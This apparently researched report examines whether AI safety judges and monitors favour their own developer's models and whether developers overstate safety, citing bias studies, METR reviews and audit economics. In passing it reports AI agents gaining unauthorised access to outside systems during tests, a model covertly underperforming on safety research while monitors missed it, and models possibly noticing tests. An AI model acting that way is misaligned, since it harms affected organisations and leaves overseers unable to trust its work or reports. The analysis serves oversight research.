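The promises about the licence and rival models have been kept for the eight months so far. This is a short period, and OpenAI might still put its best new tests only into Frontier. Comparing the faults that Promptfoo and an independent tool find in the same models would help show whether Promptfoo had begun to test Claude more thoroughly than GPT.

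Anthropic hired Humanloop's founders and most of its staff in August 2025 without buying its software, TechCrunch reported. Humanloop closed its product the following month, so its customers had to find another tool. They fared worse than Promptfoo's customers, who could check whether Promptfoo's new owner kept its promises. Hiring a team can also attract less attention from regulators than buying a company, and Ramzanali and Rajan describe Google's deal for Windsurf's leaders as hiring designed to avoid merger scrutiny. There is no evidence that Anthropic hired Humanloop's staff to remove an independent tester, and a small startup's employees may prefer to work for a larger company.

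### The evidence that would settle the question

A developer's account records would be the most useful evidence. For each toolmaker that applied for access, they would show how long the developer took to decide, the price and limits it set, and its reasons for any later suspension. Investigators could then compare how the developer treated toolmakers with how it treated similar customers that do not compete with it.

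The timing of a decline in service would help to distinguish exclusion from ordinary capacity problems. If rival security tools had more errors, slower responses or more account closures soon after the launch of Claude Code Security, while translation companies with similar usage did not, that would suggest discrimination. A similar decline for both groups would point to a shortage of computing power. Internal messages about the launch could show whether anyone intended the difference.

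Toolmakers could collect some of this evidence themselves by pooling their records of errors, response times and suspensions. A single firm can't tell whether the slow service it gets is bad luck, but 20 firms could see whether those competing with the developer consistently got slower service than the rest. They would still need the developer's help, or a court order, to learn what service the developer's own tools get.

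## Whether AI judges and monitors go easier on models from the same maker

Many AI safety tools, including Promptfoo and Petri, use one AI model to judge another. If judge models tend to overlook faults in models from their own developer, the results will favour that developer even if nobody there intends it.

Researchers have found that some models go easier on models from the same maker. But most of their experiments have models judge their own text, and only a few closely resemble the case of a company that sells both an agent and the monitor that checks it.

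### How a judge model scores an answer

A tester sends the judge a prompt containing the original request, the answer and the criteria, and software extracts a verdict from the judge's reply. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. In direct assessment, it gives one answer a score. In rubric-based evaluation, it replies yes or no to each item on a list, such as whether a medical chatbot told the user to seek emergency care.

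Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a judge may share the mistakes of the model it evaluates and fail to catch them. If their training data wrongly presented a command as harmless, an agent might run it and the judge might approve. A judge may also give higher marks to text that resembles its own writing.

Researchers have studied three separate biases in AI judges. A judge may favour text that it wrote itself. It may favour text from its model family, as when one Claude model judges another. Or it may rate an action as safer because the action appears as the judge's own earlier turn in a conversation. If a developer's agent and monitor run on different models and in separate conversations, only the second of these biases could make the monitor lenient.

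### When a model reviews its own turn

The effect of the conversation is the easiest to isolate because researchers can show a model the same action in different places. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues did this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

Each model rated code, or an agent's actions, from 0 to 10. In the baseline version, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In another, it appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the code and rated it in the same reply.

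For one set of coding problems, the researchers could run tests to find out which code worked. They then measured how well the ratings separated correct from incorrect code, using a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If someone picks one correct and one incorrect piece of code at random, then

AUROC = P(correct code gets the higher rating) + ½ × P(the ratings are equal)

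A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the approval threshold a company sets. A judge that added two points to every rating would keep the same AUROC, but it would approve more bad code if the threshold stayed the same.

In the baseline version, the AUROC was 0.99, so the ratings put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. When the model rated code it had written in an earlier turn, the AUROC fell to 0.92, or eight pairs in 100. When it wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the AUROC was 0.89, or 11 pairs in 100. The ratings of incorrect code rose more than those of correct code, which made the two harder to tell apart.

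The bias was larger in some of the other results. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

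Telling a model who had written the code made little difference. In new conversations, the average rating of insecure code typically changed by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Presenting another model's code as the judge's own turn was not enough to cause bias either, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. However, the researchers found some bias towards other models' actions in a separate set of scenarios, in which an agent handled emails and system alerts.

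These findings therefore apply mainly to self-review, and less to two products from one vendor. The biased versions of the experiment resemble a coding assistant checking its own changes before submitting them. When a separate monitor receives the agent's trace in a new conversation, the setup is closer to the baseline, even if the same company made both.

A company might still choose self-review to save money, because the model has already processed the conversation and can reuse much of that computation. The company can correct the bias without changing suppliers by copying the action into a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple scenarios, so the bias might be larger or smaller in an agent that has worked for hours.

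### Favouring one's own text and one's family's

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models judge one another's answers. On two benchmarks, software could check the judges' verdicts. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench tests whether its programs work. The researchers took the criteria that an answer had really failed, and calculated how often each judge passed the answer anyway:

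self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to miss its own failures. To measure family bias, the researchers replaced the judge's own failures with those of other models in its family.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.2 for its own programs and 11.9 for those written by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 for its own programs and 1.6 for those written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of Google's three Gemma models had ratios close to 1 on both measures.

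GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, which makes its ratios less alarming. A judge that passed 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would have a ratio of 20 but still catch 90% of its own failures. A strong model's mistakes can also be subtler and harder for any judge to catch. But when the researchers grouped programs by how difficult they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio for its own work was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the easiest group.

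The pattern was different on HealthBench, which tests medical advice. Software can't check this kind of answer, so the reference was the majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100, relative to its treatment of other models, and its ratio for gpt-oss-120b was 1.4. The two Claude models had ratios of about 0.9 for each other, so they were slightly stricter with each other than with unrelated models. On IFEval, most differences were small enough to be due to chance. Family bias therefore appears in some models on some tasks, and a buyer can't assume that every developer's judge has it.

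Judges' leniency toward their own work seems to depend partly on whether they recognise it. The researchers asked nine open-weight judges to identify their own LiveCodeBench programs. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to recognise.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference bias using pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, from OpenAI and Google, scored the answers out of 10. The researchers treated answers as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answer with an equal one twice, with the order reversed the second time. They calculated how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose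 a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no meaningful bias either way. Asking the more biased judges to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The study did not measure whether judges favoured other models from their own family.

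### How much of the bias is real

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, because a stronger model gives more correct answers and an accurate judge built on that model would often choose them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, allow for this by comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgment of the answer's quality. Another team, led by Wei-Lin Chen, used problems with known answers and, according to Pombal and colleagues, found that judges tended to favour their own answers even when those were worse.

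Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a further correction is necessary. A judge that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Their example is a model assessing a translation into a language it barely knows.

The researchers therefore took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge would choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the probability again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. On a set of open-ended requests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average, and other models' inferior answers about 32.7%, so only about 4.9 points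 of the 37.6% reflected self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. Most of the models tested were older, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The remaining bias tended to be greater in larger models, so the average may be a poor guide to current models.

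This criticism applies less to Pombal and colleagues, because their ratio already compares how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures. In a further check on HealthBench, they used only the criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, and GPT-5 was still 46% more likely to pass itself than to pass Claude.

The cause of the leniency may not matter much to a customer. Two models from one developer may fail on the same problems, and a judge built on one of them could miss the other's failures because it can't solve those problems either. Roytburg and colleagues would not count this as bias, since the judge would miss any model's failures on those problems. But the developer's own models would fail on them more often than a rival's, so the test would still overrate them.

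### Experiments closer to safety monitoring

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges showed almost no bias toward peer reviews written by models from their own family. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 research papers and asked AI systems to review them. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided whether each review had found each error. The researchers then compared the verdict of the judge from the reviewer's own family with those of the other two.

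The same-family judge credited the reviews with 1.4 percentage points fewer detections on astrophysics papers and 0.2 points fewer on machine-learning papers. At the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, favouritism was no more than 0.7 points, which is too small to matter for most purposes.

The judges had little room for favouritism, though, because they had a list of the planted errors and only had to look for them in the review. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher. When a similar panel had to decide whether criticisms of the unaltered papers were valid, without an answer key, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. A judge of an agent's safety often has no answer key either. The comparison also can't reveal a preference that all three judges share.

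*AURA-Eval* (2026) tested whether AI judges favor models from their own maker when rating the safety of AI agents. Its panel of judges was GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of four models from the same companies, the researchers took 250 samples, replaced the judge from the model's own maker with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and repeated the judging. The share of samples rated safe changed by at most 2 percentage points, and all four changes were small enough to be due to chance. But replacing one of three judges affects the result less than replacing a judge that works alone, so a monitor that works alone could have a larger bias.

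A smaller comparison suggests the opposite. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini model judged whether other models had responded safely to harmful requests, and GPT-4o rechecked 150 cases. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses as safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini judge rated 26% as safe and GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. The researchers concluded that the Gemini judge had been lenient with a model from the same maker. The figures would look the same if GPT-4o had been too strict with Gemini 3 Pro, and with so few cases some of the gap could be chance.

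### When a small bias reverses a ranking

A modest bias can matter when two models are close. Suppose model A really fails 11% of safety tests and model B fails 10%. A customer tests both with a judge from A's developer, which misses 30% of A's failures and 20% of B's. If the judge never fails a safe answer, the reported rates are

A: 11% × 0.7 = 7.7%

B: 10% × 0.8 = 8.0%

In this example, the more dangerous model now looks safer. The self-preference ratio is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5, close to what Pombal and colleagues found when GPT-5 judged its own medical advice.

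If B's figures stay the same, the ranking reverses once the judge misses more than about 27% of A's failures. If A really failed 15% of the tests, the same judge would report 10.5% and still rank A below B. *AURA-Eval* found a gap of 12.9 points in unsafe behaviour between the closest models in its frontier and general open-weight groups, which is too large for a 2-point shift to explain.

Narrow gaps can mislead customers even when the judge is unbiased. With 1,000 tests per model, chance alone would put A ahead of B more than a fifth of the time. The customer would need about 15,000 tests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point difference. The developer's bias is harder to deal with because running more tests doesn't remove it.

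### Mixed panels

Using judges from several developers can reduce the effect of one judge's bias. Suppose the customer adds two outside judges that each miss 20% of both models' failures, and uses the majority verdict. If the three judges' mistakes are independent, the panel catches 86.4% of A's failures and 89.6% of B's. It reports failure rates of 9.5% for A and 9.0% for B, which restores the correct order.

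If the outside judges missed the same failures as the developer's judge, the panel would again report 7.7% and 8.0%. Real panels fall in between. On LiveCodeBench, a panel of judges from five families reduced GPT-5's ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. Pombal and colleagues also looked at criteria that every model had failed. The judges wrongly passed the same failures more often than chance would explain, so they shared some mistakes.

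Judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. Developers may train on similar data, and some train a model on another model's answers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that two models may agree because they had similar training or had already seen the test questions. Agreement among three judges may therefore be much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

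Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges often gave different verdicts on the same output. The judges were more reliable on obvious harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Pombal and colleagues were able to reduce self-preference by dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed. Doing this in a safety test would leave some risks untested, so it makes more sense to have people review the cases on which judges disagree.

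### Human checks and known answers

Human reviewers can catch the failures a judge misses only if they also check answers the judge passed. In 1,000 tests of model A, the developer's judge would flag 77 of the 110 failures and pass 923 answers, including the other 33 failures. Reviewers who checked only the 77 flagged answers would find no mistakes by the judge. If they checked a random 80 of the answers that passed, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure.

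Zubeldia and colleagues checked their panel's verdicts on one paper against those of a human annotator, one of the researchers, who did not know how the panel had voted. The annotator agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel had credited an AI reviewer with finding an error and the annotator had not. The panel may therefore have been slightly lenient toward all the AI reviewers, which a comparison between model families would not show.

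The customer can use tests with known answers to measure a judge's bias and correct for it. If the judge misses 30% of A's failures and 20% of B's, dividing the reported failure rates by 0.7 and 0.8 gives the true rates of 11% and 10%. The customer would need about 290 known failures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those miss rates.

To find that many at these failure rates, people would have to label about 5,500 answers. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people rate each of 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that price, labeling 5,500 answers would cost $14,000 to $21,000, which a large customer or a regulator could easily afford. Experts in weapons or medicine would charge more.

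Planting errors takes less work than searching for real ones, but it can hide the bias. In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, the reviewing model looked almost perfect on code written by others and did worse on its own. The known failures should therefore come from the models the customer wants to compare, and the monitor should receive them in the same format as in normal use.

### How to isolate a same-vendor effect

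No experiment has yet cleanly tested whether a safety monitor is more lenient towards agents from its own developer. Researchers could test this by giving agents from several developers the same tasks and collecting their actions. Experts who did not know which agent had acted would label each action as safe or unsafe. Monitors built on models from each of these developers, and from some unrelated developers, would then rate every action in a new conversation with identical instructions. The monitor and the agent should never be the same model, because the experiment could not then separate favouritism towards the developer's models from favouritism towards the model's own text.

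The researchers would set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged the same share of safe actions, perhaps 1%, and then compare the shares of unsafe actions it missed. Suppose A's monitor missed 30% of the unsafe actions by A's agent and 20% of those by B's. That 10-point gap alone would not show bias, because A's agent might fail in ways that are harder to spot. If unrelated monitors missed 26% of the unsafe actions by A's agent and 20% of those by B's, then 6 of the 10 points would reflect that difficulty, and the other 4 would be the same-vendor effect. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several developers to rule out a quirk of one model.

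A second round should use the monitoring products that developers sell. Self-preference bias is a property of a model, but a company also chooses the product's instructions and its threshold for raising an alert. If A's product were more lenient towards A's agents than a monitor built on the same model with neutral instructions, the extra leniency would come from those choices. A's product could also catch more of its own agents' failures than any independent tool, if it can read reasoning or internal signals that outsiders can't get.

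## Whether developers report their own models' safety too favourably

A biased judge model can score a developer's models too favourably without anyone intending it, but people at the company decide which results go into a safety report and how to describe them. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It has usually agreed that the models posed little risk but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. In one case, Anthropic also made a public statement that was more reassuring than its private report. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have published results that made their own models look bad.

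### How an accurate report can flatter

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of attempts to make it do so, and its developer runs 20 sets of 100 attempts. The results will vary by chance, so if the developer publishes only the five best sets, their average failure rate will be about 6.5%, even though every published figure is correct. A team could unintentionally produce a similar bias by rerunning tests whose results look wrong and accepting those that look right.

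How hard testers try matters as much as which test they choose. If each attempt to get round a safeguard has a 2% chance of success, a tester who tries ten times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 100 times has an 87% chance. A statement that testers failed to get round a model's safeguards therefore means little unless it gives the number of attempts.

A developer's incentive to test a model thoroughly depends on the test. A high score on a mathematics benchmark helps to sell the model, so the developer benefits from giving it plenty of computing time. But on a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, a low score supports releasing it, so the developer benefits from stopping the test early.

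A developer can also choose which version to test. An early version may be less capable than the one customers get, and testing a version with all its safeguards on shows little about what would happen if they failed. Leaving out unreleased models can hide how fast a company is progressing. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that its rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated rate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier one.

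A developer's safety policy sets thresholds for how bad a result must be to count as a warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a revised threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's policy. A revision can correct a poorly chosen threshold, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to adjust thresholds when their models cross them. Readers can check for this by applying the old threshold to the new results, if the developer publishes enough detail.

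### METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic rated the risk of several kinds of catastrophe as of 15 July 2026. METR reviewed two parts of the report.

One section of Anthropic's Risk Report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying solely on the private version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

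The private version of the review also contained examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be justified, since they might help someone evade the monitoring, but anyone who read only the public version would have overestimated how strong it was. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, and did neither.

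In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had much more evidence for this review. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the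 unreleased models.

METR also questioned how Anthropic had described AI's effect on the speed of its research. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

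According to Brinsa, METR used the private data to calculate its own figure from one leading indicator and got 1.97. The evaluators suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with a factor of 1.3.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate does not prove that the August statement was wrong, because the models' progress also depends on things other than AI's help with research.

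On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of METR's reasoning. METR could still disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions were heavier than in an exercise earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's report on that exercise, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions,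 apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Outside testing has raised doubts about OpenAI too. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system the company used to monitor its own AI agents.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

METR had made similar criticisms before. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low, mainly on the basis of an internal survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

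The miscount probably mattered less than the small sample. Even if all 16 people had answered "no", up to 17% of comparable staff could still answer "yes", at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the upper limit would be 18%.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

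Another criticism, which applies to almost any safety test, is that the model may notice it is being tested. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4.6 might have noticed the tests, which could have weakened the results. If a model behaves better when tested, its developer can run every test properly, publish everything and still overstate the model's safety.

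In the February and August reports, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions about catastrophic risk but criticised its case for them. METR's agreement is only limited reassurance about Anthropic's methods, because a developer that always concludes the risk is low will be right while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, however poor its tests are. The methods will matter more once models can do serious harm.

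Anthropic has not always chosen the most favourable rating. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are automatic filters, and acknowledged that its best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to measure further progress. Less reassuringly, the report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, although AI judges sometimes favour models from their own family.

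### Incidents that came to light in stages

A developer can also report its models' safety too favourably because it has not looked hard enough for problems. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records of test runs.

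That search missed a set of runs in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across these runs in August while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them. The company then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing for an outside review had therefore exposed a gap in the first search before METR saw the records.

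Anthropic also changed how it described the incidents. According to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). It later retreated from that position. Its chief executive, Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

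In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A customer told only about the security failings might have concluded that the models needed no correction.

In another case, an outside tester reported the problem first. The British government's AI Security Institute announced on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic could not have kept the result secret, because the institute had run the tests itself.

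### Results published against the developer's interest

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings. Although a company has reason to be harsh when testing a rival, Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 model was overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

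A month later OpenAI released *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared each model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in about 40%. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish a ranking that favoured a competitor. But the benchmark measures usefulness, and coming second would not have given anyone a reason to delay GPT-5.

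OpenAI's disclosures about misbehaving agents were potentially more damaging. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026. But its disclosures may not always be prompt. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when they framed it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

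This was an unflattering thing to publish about a flagship model. It also suggests another way a safety report could be wrong, even if staff report the results in good faith. If a developer used such a model to build its safety tests, the tests might be less thorough than the staff believed.

### Comparing developers' scores with independent ones

Comparing a developer's score with an independent tester's score on the same test measures favourable reporting more directly. For example, in December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch found that it solved about 10%.

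OpenAI's score was about 15 percentage points higher than Epoch's, but this does not show that OpenAI's figure was false. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software. The released version also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Even so, a customer who expected the higher score from the released model would have been disappointed.

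METR's work on Anthropic offers a less direct comparison. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Neither explanation would mean that Anthropic had exaggerated its latest models' abilities.

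Both comparisons concern what models can do, and their results cannot be applied to safety tests. A developer that tries hard to get a high score in mathematics may try much less hard to find out whether its model can help with a cyberattack. An independent tester would then tend to get a lower score than the developer in mathematics and a higher one on cyberattacks. Averaging the two differences could make the developer look unbiased even though both its scores were flattering.

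No published study appears to have repeated a large, representative sample of developers' safety tests, so nobody knows how much the developers' results usually differ from those of repeat tests, or whether the difference usually favours the developer.

### Why the known cases do not give a rate

The number of known cases of leniency does not show how lenient a developer is, because it also depends on how closely outsiders look. Suppose developer A judges its own model too leniently in 10 of its 100 safety tests, and outsiders check all of them. Developer B does so in 40 of its 100 tests, but outsiders check only ten, chosen at random. If the checks catch every case they cover, the public will hear of ten cases at A and about four at B, although B is too lenient four times as often.

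Much of the evidence above concerns Anthropic, partly because it publishes long risk reports and has let METR examine them. Its prominence here is therefore little guide to how it compares with a developer that publishes less. Counting honest disclosures has the same weakness, because a developer decides which unfavourable results to release and outsiders rarely learn about the rest.

Registering tests in advance would reveal some of the results that developers leave out. Before testing began, the developer would give an outside body a list of the tests, the version of the model, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure. If it registered 60 tests and reported 45, readers would know to ask about the other 15. The outside body could keep the questions secret until testing was over, so nobody could train a model on them.

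A register would also show whether a developer had changed a threshold or planned it from the start. Developers could still register easy tests, or run quick trials in private and register only the tests their models were likely to pass.

Repeating a random sample of the registered tests would catch scores that an outsider cannot reproduce. If six of 60 results were too favourable, repeating ten tests would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the six, and repeating 20 would have a 92% chance. The outside body should choose the sample after the developer has submitted its results. Otherwise the developer could take more care over the tests it knew someone would repeat.

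Reruns could also show whether small differences add up to a bias. Suppose outsiders repeated 40 safety tests with the same model version and the same number of attempts. If only chance were at work, the developer's score would be more favourable than the outsiders' in about 20 tests. It would be more favourable in 28 or more less than 1% of the time, assuming the tests were independent. Repeating this for each large developer would give the first real estimate of how much their results overstate safety, and would show whether developers that also sell safety tools are more lenient than those that do not.

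## What auditing, credit rating, pollution inspection and advertising show

Nobody has repeated a large sample of AI developers' safety tests, but economists have checked the work of auditors and raters in other industries who had a stake in the results. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors hid most of the violations they should have reported. When a randomised experiment there changed how auditors were chosen and paid, false reports fell sharply. Research on credit ratings also suggests that conflicts of interest distort results, but less conclusively, and research on company audits is divided. In advertising there is one well-known case and no comparable study, but that case is the closest of the four to a developer testing its own model.

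### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, many heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, when the work at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000.

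Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, and they randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
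- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants still under the old system. About 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 85% of the readings the auditors had reported, so the auditors had hidden roughly two-thirds of the violations. For soot and dust, the engineers found 59% of readings above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

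The false readings also clustered just below the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' soot and dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Outsiders could look for the same pattern in AI developers' safety scores without repeating any tests. Finding it would not prove dishonesty, because a developer that stopped improving a model as soon as it passed would also produce many scores just below the threshold.

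Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly in water pollution. Part of that drop came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop was between 0.11 and 0.14. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

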